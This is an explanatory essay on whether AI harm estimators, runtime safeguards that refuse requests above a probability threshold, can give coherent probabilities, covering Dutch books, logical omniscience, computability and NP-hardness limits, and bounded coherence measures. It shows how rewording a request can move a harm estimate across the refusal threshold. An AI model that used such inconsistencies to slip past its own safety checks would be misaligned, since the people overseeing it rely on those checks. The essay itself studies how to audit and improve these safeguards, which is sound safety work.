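# Logical non-omniscience and the coherence a bounded harm estimator can achieve

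## What does it mean for estimates of harm to be coherent?

Some proposed safeguards for AI systems use a harm estimator. Before the system answers a request or takes an action, the estimator returns the probability that doing so leads to a specified harm, such as a death or a large theft. The system declines if this estimate reaches a threshold that the designers chose beforehand, and otherwise goes ahead. With a threshold of 8%, for example, it would answer a request if the estimate were 6% but not if it were 9%.

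In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a simple form of the rule, which is to reject a candidate output or action if it is too likely to violate a safety constraint. They reasoned that the check has to run while the system is in use because nobody can test every possible pair of query and output in advance.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero. At its centre sits a Predictor, a model that estimates whether statements about the world are true and that has, if training works as intended, no goals of its own; the surrounding code consults it about possible harm before releasing an answer. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure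 a 55% chance of success, and the estimated chance that telling the user so would cause a designated harm is 30%, so the system withholds its answer. (The exact rule compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent, a refinement that can wait.)

The threshold rule uses one number, but the same estimator can answer many questions about the same request, and many of those questions are logically connected. For example, a harm that can happen in two ways is at least as likely as either way alone. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, points out that such predictors evaluate each question separately, so their answers to related questions need not come from a single probability distribution. LawZero's researchers expect the same of their own design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson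 and colleagues (2026) describe the fast estimates that a neural network produces in one pass as "potentially incoherent", and they add a slower reasoning step partly to improve on them.

### Coherence over a finite list of statements

A set of probabilities for a finite list of statements is coherent if and only if at least one probability distribution over the logically possible cases yields all of those probabilities at once. To check this, one lists the cases in enough detail that each settles whether every statement is true or false, then looks for such a distribution. A distribution gives each case a weight of zero or more, the weights sum to one, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the cases in which it is true.

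Let there be $n$ statements and $m$ cases, and let $M_{ij}$ equal 1 if statement $i$ is true in case $j$ and 0 otherwise. The stated probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$ are coherent exactly when some probability distribution $\pi$ over the cases satisfies $M\pi = p$. Once someone has written down $M$, testing for coherence is a matter of linear algebra, as *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes.

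For example, a user might ask for help with a stolen access code that works only once. A thief could use it to empty a bank account (route A) or to erase a hospital's records (route B), but not both. The estimator answers three questions, giving a 4% probability of harm by route A, 5% by route B and 6% by either route. The refusal threshold is 8%.

| Possible case | Harm by route A | Harm by route B | Harm by either route |
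|---|---|---|---|
| The thief uses route A | true | false | true |
| The thief uses route B | false | true | true |
| Neither happens | false | false | false |
| **Stated probability** | **4%** | **5%** | **6%** |

In any distribution over the three cases, the probability of "either route" is the sum of the probabilities of the two routes. The estimator's first two answers add up to 9%, but it returned 6% for "either route", which is 3 percentage points less, so no distribution can give all three answers.

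Given the same request and the same three estimates, the system may answer or decline depending on which figure its designers chose to compare with the threshold. It answers if they chose the estimator's 6% for harm by either route, but declines if they chose the sum of its separate estimates for the two routes, which is 9%.

### Dutch books

Probability theorists have long used betting to show what is wrong with such numbers. They treat each stated probability as a price. If the estimator gives a statement 6%, it will buy or sell, for 6 euros, a contract that pays 100 euros if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets at someone's stated prices that loses that person money whatever happens. In the example, a bettor buys the contract on "either route" for 6 euros and sells the contracts on route A and route B for 4 and 5 euros, which leaves the bettor 3 euros ahead at the start.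 If the thief takes route A, the bettor collects 100 euros on one contract and pays out 100 on another, and the same holds for route B. If the thief takes neither, no contract pays, so the bettor keeps the 3 euros in every case.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti generalises this to any finite set of stated probabilities, which is incoherent if and only if a Dutch book against it exists. Suppose the numbers are coherent, so that some distribution yields them all. Under that distribution, a contract on a statement with probability $p_i$ costs $p_i$ and pays $p_i$ on average, so its expected profit is zero, and so is that of any combination of such contracts. A quantity that averages zero cannot be positive in every case, so no bettor has a sure gain. Conversely, the coherent sets of numbers form a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners are the possible cases. An incoherent set is a point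 outside this solid, so a plane separates the two, and the coefficients of that plane are the stakes of a Dutch book.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing in "Truth and Probability", and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that probabilities obeying the axioms are safe from a sure loss. Philosophers still argue over what the theorem shows about rationality. Someone with incoherent probabilities can decline to bet. A bettor could also reverse the same contracts and give them a sure gain, which Alan Hájek turned into a parody, the "Czech Book Argument", for violating the axioms. These objections challenge the claim that incoherence is bad because it costs money. They apply much less to Ramsey and de Finetti's view that a Dutch book exposes a kind of inconsistency. That view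 suits harm estimators better because nobody trades with them. The 3-point gap is a problem for them because the decision to answer or refuse depends on how the designers put the question.

### How much incoherence?

A Dutch book by itself gives a yes or a no. A bettor who has found one can multiply every stake by a thousand and make a thousand times the profit, and for this reason Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, count violations and do not report their size. Measuring the size requires a cap on the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, let the bettor wager one unit in total and ask for the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

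$$\ell_\infty(p) \;=\; \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\; \min_{j}\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on statement $i$, with a negative stake being a bet against it, and the sum is the bettor's net gain if case $j$ occurs. The inner minimum is a portfolio's gain in its worst case, and the outer maximum of this gain over portfolios is the arbitrage profit. In the example, the best portfolio stakes one third on "either route" and one third against each of the separate routes. If the thief takes route A, the gain is $(0.94 - 0.96 + 0.05)/3 = 0.01$, and it is the same in the other two cases. The arbitrage profit is therefore 0.01, or one cent per euro staked. This is a third of the 3-point gap because the bettor has to spread the unit over three contracts.

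The same quantity has a second meaning that involves no betting at all. Andrews and Sarkar prove that

$$\ell_\infty(p) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\;\; \max_{i}\;\; \bigl|(M\pi)_i - p_i\bigr|$$

The arbitrage profit is the distance from the stated numbers to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single number. The proof treats the problem as a game in which the bettor picks stakes and an opponent picks a distribution over cases. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor does best to put the whole unit on the statement whose number is furthest from its value under that distribution, and earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

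For the access code, the nearest coherent set is 3%, 4% and 7%, which changes each number by one percentage point. Measuring distance by squared error, a common alternative, gives the same set. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) develops a family of such measures and gives conditions under which the nearest coherent set is unique.

The repaired estimate of harm by either route is 7%, which is still under the 8% threshold, so the system still answers. Other repairs are just as coherent. One could keep the 4% and the 5% and raise the total to 9%, in which case the system refuses, or keep the 6% and shrink the parts. Coherence rules out keeping all three numbers but doesn't determine which to change. An arbitrage profit of 0.01 therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimate behind a refusal is off by at most one percentage point. It measures the smallest correction that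 could restore coherence, and the correction needed to make the estimate accurate may be larger.

The arbitrage profit also depends on which statements are on the list. If the estimator had given only the 4% and the 5%, the profit would have been zero, because many distributions yield those two numbers. Andrews and Sarkar observe that adding statements can raise the profit but never lower it. An estimator that scores zero on one list may therefore score worse on a longer one.

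An estimator can also overestimate the whole relative to its parts. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a language model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The parts sum to 0.7833, so the estimate for the whole is too large, and the arbitrage profit is about 0.011. An estimator that made this error about harm would refuse some requests that its estimates for the parts would let through.

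### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherent estimates can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. Because the forecaster puts all probability on one outcome, the forecasts are consistent with each other and no Dutch book exists. Similarly, a harm estimator that returns 0% for route A, 0% for route B and 0% for either route, whatever the request, allows no arbitrage profit but never refuses anything.

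Even an ideal reasoner can be coherent and wrong. The Scientist AI's Predictor aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow by exact calculation from a set of starting probabilities (the prior) and the data. These probabilities are coherent by construction, but Bengio and colleagues allow that they can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are too few. Conversely, *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that losing to a Dutch book, a sequence of bets that guarantees a loss, does not make any of the forecasts empirically inaccurate. The paper studies such bets against a forecaster whose present valuations disagree with those it expects to hold after learning more.

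A calibrated estimator can still be incoherent. An estimator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about one in twenty requests given 5% leads to harm. Kato gives an example in which half of the requests in a collection lead to harm. The estimator assigns 100% to "this request leads to harm" when that is true and 0% when it is false, but it always assigns 50% to "this request does not lead to harm". Both sets of answers are calibrated, since half of the statements that got 50% are true. Yet the two probabilities for each request sum to 50% or 150% instead of 100%, so the estimator is incoherent on every request.

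Calibration and coherence are still linked for averages. Kato shows that if an estimator is calibrated on each question separately, its average answers must be coherent, because they equal the true frequencies, which are always coherent. Suppose the access-code numbers were averages over thousands of similar requests, with 4% for route A, 5% for route B, and 6% for either. The true frequencies obey the addition rule and the averages miss it by 3 points, so the errors on the three questions must total at least 3 points. We can therefore tell that the estimator is miscalibrated on at least one question without any record of what happened after the requests, but we cannot tell which.

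Coherence is useful for auditing a harm estimator because it can be checked without waiting for outcomes. Checking calibration requires outcomes, which arrive late or never. When the harm is grave and rare, waiting for enough cases to check the frequencies would defeat the purpose of the safeguard. A coherence check needs only the estimator's own answers and the logical relations between the questions. It can reveal a faulty estimator, as the averages above do, but passing is weak evidence that an estimator is good, since the one that always returns 0% also passes.

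### Paraphrases and logical omniscience

The simplest requirement of coherence is paraphrase consistency, which means that a claim should get the same probability however it is worded. Filbry and colleagues call this extensionality and treat it as a precondition for the other requirements. Bets pay out on events, so if probabilities attach to descriptions of events instead, the axioms of probability have nothing to constrain. An estimator that gives two wordings of a claim different probabilities can be Dutch-booked with two contracts. A bettor buys the claim under the lower-priced wording, sells it under the higher-priced one, and keeps the difference.

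Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, gave a 3% probability when asked whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. In a separate conversation, it gave 10% when asked whether the death toll from that conflict would reach four figures before 2027. A later section covers how often models do this. Neither question asked for anything dangerous, but the same inconsistency could affect harm estimates. If two wordings of one request drew harm estimates of 3% and 10%, a system that refused requests above 8% would answer one and refuse the other.

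Deciding whether two sentences make the same claim is itself a logical judgement, and it is easy to get wrong. In another of Filbry and colleagues' pairs, one question is whether courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal voting, and the other is whether courts will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so "block" is arguably the broader claim. On that reading, the open model Qwen 2.5's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" are coherent. Gemini's answers of 30% and 35% are incoherent on either reading, since the narrower claim got the higher number. Kato warns that if an auditor enters a logical relation wrongly, a statistically sound test will refute the wrong thing.

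The access-code example has the same dependence. Its three numbers are incoherent only because the code works once, which rules out harm by both routes. If the code worked twice, harm by both routes would be possible and the numbers could be coherent. For example, probabilities of 1% for route A alone, 2% for route B alone, 3% for both and 94% for neither give the stated 4% for route A, 5% for route B and 6% for at least one of them. To recognize the incoherence, the estimator has to infer "not both" from "works only once".

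That inference is trivial, but the definition of coherence does not distinguish trivial inferences from hard ones. The table of possible cases has to be correct, and a correct table reflects every logical relation among the statements, including those nobody has worked out yet. The axioms also require probability 1 for logical truths. Suppose a request includes a long computer program and its input, and the question is whether running the program erases a disk. If the program involves no chance, its text and input determine the answer, so the coherent probability given both is either 0% or 100%. An estimator that returns 40% because it has not traced the program is incoherent, even if its caution is sensible.

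Full coherence requires what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and recognizing every logical consequence without effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth, when it is one. Confidence of one half seems more reasonable for this person than a certainty that nothing they know supports, yet anything short of certainty exposes them to a sure loss in betting. The person betting against them may not know how to exploit this either, since finding the right bets can require knowing a very complicated logical truth. No general procedure can decide whether any given sentence is a logical truth, so no estimator that has to compute its answers can be fully coherent.

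## Why can no real system be fully coherent?

The requirement of logical omniscience comes from three axioms that look harmless. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. Every logical truth has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose that $A$ logically implies $B$. Then $A$ and "not $B$" cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to the probability of "$A$ or not $B$", which is at most 1. Since "$B$ or not $B$" is a logical truth, the probability of "not $B$" is $1 - P(B)$. Together these give

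$$P(A) + 1 - P(B) \le 1, \quad \text{so} \quad P(A) \le P(B).$$

A statement is therefore at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If $A$ and $B$ imply each other, each is at least as probable as the other, so they have equal probability.

This derivation holds however hard it is to see that $A$ implies $B$. Suppose a coherent estimator gives 99% to each of ten statements about a chemical procedure, and the ten together imply that the product is a nerve agent. Each statement has a 1% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. The estimator must then give at least 90% to the product being a nerve agent, even if the proof would take hundreds of pages and nobody has written it.

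Logical models of knowledge have the same problem. In the standard model, which Halpern and Pucella describe in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. This makes the agent logically omniscient, so the model is a poor fit for computer security, where we may need to reason about an attacker who cannot factor a large number.

### A distant digit of pi

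In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good used the claim that the millionth digit of pi is a 7 to illustrate the problem. A long enough calculation would prove or disprove the claim, so its probability has to be 1 or 0. But nobody had done the calculation, and Good thought it natural, at least for betting, to put the probability at about one in ten. He conceded that under his own theory of probability, as under most others, he had to reject that judgement.

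*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) derives the same result in one step for the 87,653rd digit. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement follows from any statement. By the inequality above, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, observed in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967) that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

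Good had already proposed a repair. One of his axioms gave equivalent propositions the same probability, and he suggested applying it only once "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A person who assigns the digit a probability of one in ten is then reasonable until someone does the calculation. If a contradiction turns up in a set of beliefs, Good would call them "now unreasonable" rather than unreasonable all along. He added that chess players and applied mathematicians constantly rely on claims they find likely but haven't proved.

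Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) goes further by replacing logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person, meaning anything the person does not know to be false. Hacking also denied that people automatically know the consequences of what they know. Someone can know $A$, and know that $A$ implies $B$, without having inferred $B$. On his account, the axioms constrain a person's probabilities only through the logical facts that the person knows.

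### Arithmetic rules out a computable solution

Both repairs weaken the axioms, so it matters whether a program could satisfy the original ones. A program can give probability 1 to every logical truth, even though no procedure can recognize them all, as long as it also gives probability 1 to some other sentences. For example, in a world that contains a single object, a computer can work out whether any sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") is true, since "all objects" and "some object" both refer to that one object. A program that returns 1 for the sentences true in this world and 0 for the rest is coherent as far as pure logic goes.

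The trick fails once the estimator also has to respect arithmetic, as a harm estimator must, because a question about what a computer program will do amounts to a question about whole numbers. The usual axioms for whole numbers, those of Peano arithmetic, are strong enough to prove the result of any computation that finishes. Coherence over such a theory, as Haim Gaifman defined it in 1964 and *Logical Induction* (2016) restates it, means that every theorem gets probability 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and when the theory proves two sentences incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

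Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function meets these conditions for Peano arithmetic. They show that anyone with such a function could build something that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

Suppose that a program can approximate the probability $P$ of any sentence as closely as one likes. List all the sentences of arithmetic and go through them in order, each time accepting either the sentence or its negation. The rule is that the conjunction of everything accepted so far must keep a probability above zero. Some choice always satisfies the rule. If $C$ is the conjunction so far and $\varphi$ is the next sentence, then

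$$P(C \wedge \varphi) + P(C \wedge \neg\varphi) = P(C) > 0,$$

so at least one of the two terms is positive. The program approximates both terms more and more closely until one of them is clearly above zero, and accepts the corresponding sentence.

The accepted sentences form a complete theory, since for every sentence they include either it or its negation. They are also consistent with Peano arithmetic. If the axioms refuted some finite group of accepted sentences, coherence would require the group's conjunction to have probability 0, but the rule has kept that probability above 0. A computer can decide whether any given sentence is in the theory by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence.

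No theory can have all three properties. Gödel's method gives a sentence $G$ that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "the procedure rejects $G$". If the procedure accepts $G$, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the computation finishes, and so it proves that $G$ is false. If the procedure rejects $G$, Peano arithmetic proves that as well, and so it proves that $G$ is true. In both cases the accepted theory contradicts the axioms, so the program for $P$ cannot exist. The argument holds however much time or memory the program has.

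Mercier and colleagues also note that a program can compute some coherent distributions in the limit, meaning that it produces a sequence of guesses for each sentence that converges on the right probability. But no one can tell at any stage how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that this is no more useful to finite beings than having no procedure at all. Their conclusion is fair for a safeguard that has to answer immediately, though it may be too harsh for a system that can keep revising its estimates.

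A natural extra condition makes coherence even harder to achieve. If someone is certain, for each number $n$, that a program has not erased the disk by step $n$, it seems they should be certain that it never will. More generally, the probability that some number has a property should be the limit of the probabilities that one of the first $n$ numbers has it. If a program never erases the disk, we can prove in arithmetic, for each $n$, that the disk is intact at step $n$, so the condition forces the probability of eventual erasure to be exactly 0. If the program does erase the disk, we can prove that too, and the probability is exactly 1. An algorithm that estimated these probabilities to within 25 percentage points could therefore determine which programs ever erase the disk, but Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Mercier and colleagues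 prove the stronger result that no formula in the language of arithmetic can define probabilities that meet the condition.

These theorems are about a single program that handles infinitely many sentences. For any finite list of sentences, coherent numbers exist, and a program could look them up in a table. Every deployed model has a maximum input length, so the theorems don't rule out coherent answers to everything it can be asked. But results from complexity theory suggest that filling in the table could take a great deal of work.

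### Finite questions can still be too hard

The simplest setting is propositional logic, in which formulas combine basic yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not". It has no arithmetic, and a computer can settle every question by going through the cases, as in the three-case table for the stolen access code. With 300 basic statements, however, the table can have $2^{300}$ columns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

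George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that checking whether the probabilities stated for a list of formulas are coherent is NP-complete. A computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, but an algorithm that quickly found the answer in every instance would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, in areas such as scheduling and circuit design, for which no one has found a fast algorithm despite decades of work. Almost all complexity theorists expect that no such algorithm exists.

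Verification is quick because, by a standard fact of linear algebra, any coherent list of $n$ probabilities can be produced by a distribution over at most $n+1$ cases, however many cases there are. Deciding whether a list is coherent is hard because it includes satisfiability, the first problem proved NP-complete. A formula can have probability 1 exactly when some case makes it true. Adding probabilities can also make an easy problem hard. If each formula joins at most two basic statements with "or", a computer can quickly tell whether all the formulas can be true together, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that the probabilistic version of this problem is NP-complete.

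An estimator built around a single distribution doesn't need the check, but calculating exact probabilities from that distribution can also be hard. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram of variables with arrows between them, where each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The tables together define one distribution, so all the probabilities it implies are coherent. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating them exactly is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. This is because a network can represent each basic statement as a fair coin and include further variables that compute whether a formula is true. The last variable then has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some case makes the formula true.

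Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too, even if the estimate of a conditional probability only has to be within some fixed error below 50 percentage points. To see how this can happen, we can add another fair coin to the coin network, and an alarm that sounds if the coin lands heads and the formula is true, or if it lands tails and some extremely rare event occurs. If no case makes the formula true, the probability of heads given that the alarm sounded is 0%. If at least one case does, and the rare event is rare enough, the probability is close to 100%. An estimate within the fixed error is therefore enough to determine whether the formula can be true.

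All these hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that no fast algorithm solves every instance, unless those thousands of problems turn out to be easy, but the instances a harm estimator has to solve may still be easy. The access-code questions take a few seconds to answer by hand, and fast exact methods exist for networks whose arrows form a tree.

Approximation is also easy when there is no evidence to take into account. A computer can simulate a Bayesian network from the top down and count how often an event occurs. About 26,500 runs are enough to estimate the event's probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however large the network is. But when there is evidence, the computer has to discard every run that doesn't match it. If only one run in a million matches, the same precision takes about 26 billion runs. Better sampling methods often need far fewer,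 but Dagum and Luby's theorem means that none is likely to work every time.

### Coherence alone is cheap

An estimator can be perfectly coherent on propositional questions with very little computation. It fixes one imagined world in advance by declaring each basic statement true or false, then answers 100% if a formula is true in that world and 0% if it isn't. This takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula. The answers are coherent because they come from a probability distribution that puts all its weight on that one world. Checking whether numbers supplied by someone else are coherent is NP-complete, but an estimator that chooses its own numbers can pick ones that are easy to keep coherent.

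The method is useless as a safeguard. If no thief ever uses an access code in the imagined world, the method gives that harm a probability of 0%, which never leads to a refusal. The method also cannot learn from evidence. A Bayesian updates on evidence by dividing the probability that the claim and the evidence are both true by the probability of the evidence. If the evidence is true in the imagined world, its probability is already 1, so nothing changes. If the evidence is false there, its probability is 0, so the formula divides by zero.

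Mercier and colleagues find the same defect in one of their limit-computable distributions for arithmetic, which gives every sentence a probability of either 0 or 1. They fix it by averaging several such distributions that disagree about the empirical facts, so that evidence can shift weight from some to others. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), following Gaifman, describes coherent distributions in general this way, as weighted mixtures of complete and consistent ways to assign truth values.

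A propositional estimator can use the same fix. It could draw 1,000 imagined worlds at random from a good model of reality, keep them fixed, and report the fraction in which a statement is true. Those fractions are exactly coherent because they come from a single distribution, and without evidence they are also reasonable estimates. But a user's request is evidence, and it is usually long and very specific. There may be no one in any of the 1,000 worlds who makes that exact request, which would leave the estimator with no matching worlds to count. It must then build new worlds that fit the request, which is the hard conditional problem again. If it builds a different set for each question, its answers need not be coherent.

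### Does an unreachable ideal still have authority?

It is fair to ask why anyone should hold a system to a standard it cannot meet. Bayesians can reply that their theory describes ideal rationality. *Settling the Unsettled*, an essay on belief and degrees of rationality, points out that this reply does not tell us what it would be for an actual person to have rational probabilities.

Hacking changes the standard. An unproven theorem and its negation are both possible as far as a person knows, so giving the theorem a probability of 0.5 breaks no rule. This standard risks excusing too much, because an estimator that recognizes no logical relations can never violate one. Halpern and Pucella discuss a formal device with the same weakness, "impossible worlds" in which the laws of logic can fail. In the access code example, an estimator could give 1% to a world in which the thief uses route A,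 5% to one in which the thief uses route B, 91% to one in which neither happens, and the remaining 3% to an impossible world in which the thief uses route A but "harm by either route" is false. It would then give 4% to route A, 5% to route B and 6% to either, the same numbers that a bettor could exploit.

Those who side with Hacking can respond by adding back a few requirements. Mercier and colleagues suggest, as a possible middle ground, requiring only that someone who has learned $A$ and that $A$ implies $B$ be certain of $B$. This rule covers single steps of reasoning but not the long chains that make omniscience impossible. Checks of local coherence are similarly limited, since they cover only small groups of related statements.

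Other philosophers keep the strict standard and treat it as an ideal to approach. Critics such as Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga had objected that appealing to ideal rationality makes the probability axioms either irrelevant to real people or implausible. In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Zynda (1996) replied that an unattainable ideal can still guide us if it lets us tell which of two imperfect states is closer to it, and he worked out a way to rank incoherent beliefs as more or less coherent.

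A ranking doesn't explain why closer is better. Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Part of her case is that any incoherent set of probabilities can be moved towards coherence in a way that is certain to improve accuracy and also reduces the loss to a Dutch book. In the access code example, replacing the estimates of 4%, 5% and 6% with the nearest coherent set of 3%, 4% and 7% slightly reduces the total squared error whatever happens. The error falls from 0.0077 to 0.0074 if neither harm occurs, from 1.8077 to 1.8074 if the thief takes route A, and by the same 0.0003 if the thief takes route B.

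Staffel's argument supports repairing incoherence in the right way, but it doesn't show that the more coherent of any two estimators is more accurate. An estimator that always returns 0% is a counterexample. Babic (2020), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, also points out that ordinary Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on the data.

Suppose the estimator also gives 12% to someone logging in with the stolen code, which both harms require. If it learns that someone has logged in, it divides its three estimates by 0.12 and gets about 33% for route A, 42% for route B and 50% for either. The gap between its estimate for either route and the sum of its estimates for A and B grows from 3 percentage points to 25, and the arbitrage profit grows from 0.01 to about 0.083. If it learns that nobody has logged in, all three estimates drop to zero and the incoherence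 disappears. The estimator's final coherence therefore depends on an event unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. Staffel's side can fairly answer that the 3-point error was there from the start and the login only magnified it, which is a reason to correct small incoherences before the evidence arrives.

A bounded system often cannot follow the advice to move to the nearest coherent set, because finding that set for a long list of formulas is at least as hard as checking whether the list is coherent. Defenders of the ideal can reply that a standard for evaluating a system doesn't also have to be a procedure the system can follow. An auditor can choose a few statements whose logical relations are easy to write down and measure how far an estimator falls short of coherence on those.

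For a harm estimator, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Both would reject the access-code numbers once someone has pointed out that a code which works once cannot serve for both thefts. They disagree about logical relations that the estimator has not derived. Hacking's standard protects the estimator only against a bettor who has no more logical information than it does, and this weakness matters more for a safeguard than for a person forming an opinion. Garrabrant and colleagues, citing the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that a bookie can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Their own criterion, logical induction, therefore allows the bettor to know more but limits the bettor's computing time. The person who writes a harmful request may well have worked out something about it that the estimator has not, which is a good reason to keep measuring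 estimators against full coherence even though none of them can reach it.

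## How much coherence can a fixed computing budget buy?

An estimator that must answer a request immediately can still meet some of the requirements of coherence, and its designers can choose which. They can stop requiring it to know certain logical facts, or they can have it check only small groups of statements at a time. Philosophers proposed versions of both ideas before computer scientists worked out how much computation they require.

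### Doubt about logical facts

Daniel Garber's "Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory" (1983) discusses a puzzle from the history of physics. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies the extra shift. This made physicists more confident in the theory, but the increase is hard to explain by Bayesian updating. Physicists already gave the shift a probability of about 1, so updating on it would change almost nothing. The new information was that the theory entails the shift, which a logically omniscient reasoner would have known as soon as Einstein wrote the theory down.

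Garber's solution was to let the reasoner be uncertain about entailment. For each pair of ordinary sentences $A$ and $B$, he added a new sentence, "$A$ entails $B$", and treated it as a basic statement with no internal structure. The reasoner's probabilities must be coherent with respect to "and", "or" and "not", but "$A$ entails $B$" can have a probability between 0 and 1. To connect the new sentences to their meaning, Garber also required the reasoner to give zero probability to the combination in which $A$ is true, $A$ entails $B$, and $B$ is false.

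In the stolen access code example, the estimator gave 4% to harm by route A, 5% to route B and 6% to either. Those numbers imply a 3% chance that the thief uses both routes, since 4 + 5 − 6 = 3. Let $E$ be the sentence "'the code works only once' entails 'the thief does not use both routes'". The estimator gives probability 1 to the code working only once, so by Garber's rule the whole 3% must fall in cases where $E$ is false. The three estimates are therefore coherent as long as the estimator gives $E$ a probability of at most 97%.

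Suppose the estimator is exactly 97% sure of $E$, and then someone proves $E$ to it. It drops the 3% probability that $E$ is false and rescales the rest, which leaves about 1% for route A, 2% for route B and 3% for either. Now suppose it was only 50% sure of $E$, and that $E$ was true in every case where the thief uses a single route. The same proof doubles the probabilities of those cases, giving 2%, 4% and 6%. The estimator started with the same three numbers and learned the same fact, but its final estimate of harm is twice as high. Garber's rules allow doubt about entailments but don't determine how much. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem for any proposal that suspends the rules of probability until someone has proved the implication.

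Garber's reasoner still has to recognize every logical truth built from "and", "or" and "not", which can take an infeasible amount of work. Haim Gaifman's "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004) avoids this by requiring coherence only over a limited set of sentences, and only with respect to proofs that stay inside that set. A theorem can then have a probability below 1 if every proof of it uses a sentence outside the set.

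The computation required now depends on the size of the set. Ten statements have at most 1,024 combinations of truth values, which a computer can list quickly. But an estimator that answers thousands of questions needs many such sets, and its estimates can conflict across sets even if they are coherent within each one.

### A ladder of bounded traders

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, turns small sets into a scale. He imagines traders, algorithms that bet against an estimator's stated probabilities, and limits each trader to contracts on at most $k$ related statements. Let $\ell_k$ be the largest profit per unit staked that any such trader can guarantee:

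$$\ell_k(p) \;=\; \max_{|S| \le k}\; \ell_\infty(p_S)$$

Here $S$ is a group of statements, $p_S$ is the list of probabilities the estimator gave them, and $\ell_\infty$ is the arbitrage profit defined earlier. The payoff from a trader's bets on the statements in $S$ depends only on their truth values, so $\ell_k$ is zero exactly when every group of up to $k$ statements is coherent on its own.

Pairs are enough to enforce the rules for paraphrases and for a statement and its negation. Triples add rules such as the one linking "$A$ and $B$" to $A$ and to $B$. A trader who may use four contracts can also place any bet that needs only three, so each level is at least as strict as the one below it:

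$$\ell_2 \le \ell_3 \le \dots \le \ell_n = \ell_\infty$$

The access code shows that a level can be strictly stronger than the last. Its three estimates are coherent in pairs and incoherent together.

| Group | What logic requires | Estimates | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, route B | the sum is at most 100% | 4% + 5% = 9% | 0 |
| Route A, either route | A is at most "either" | 4% and 6% | 0 |
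| Route B, either route | B is at most "either" | 5% and 6% | 0 |
| All three | A + B = "either" | 9% and 6% | 0.01 |

The gap between levels can be much wider. Suppose a thief can use only one of three routes and the estimator gives each a 50% probability. Any two add to 100%, which is allowed, but all three add to 150%. A trader who sells a third of a contract on each route collects 50 cents and pays out at most 33 cents, so the arbitrage profit rises from zero at level 2 to one-sixth at level 3.

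Checking all the statements together is NP-complete, whereas for a fixed $k$ the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of statements. That number still rises quickly as $k$ increases. A list of 100 statements contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, about 75 million groups of five and about 17 trillion groups of ten.

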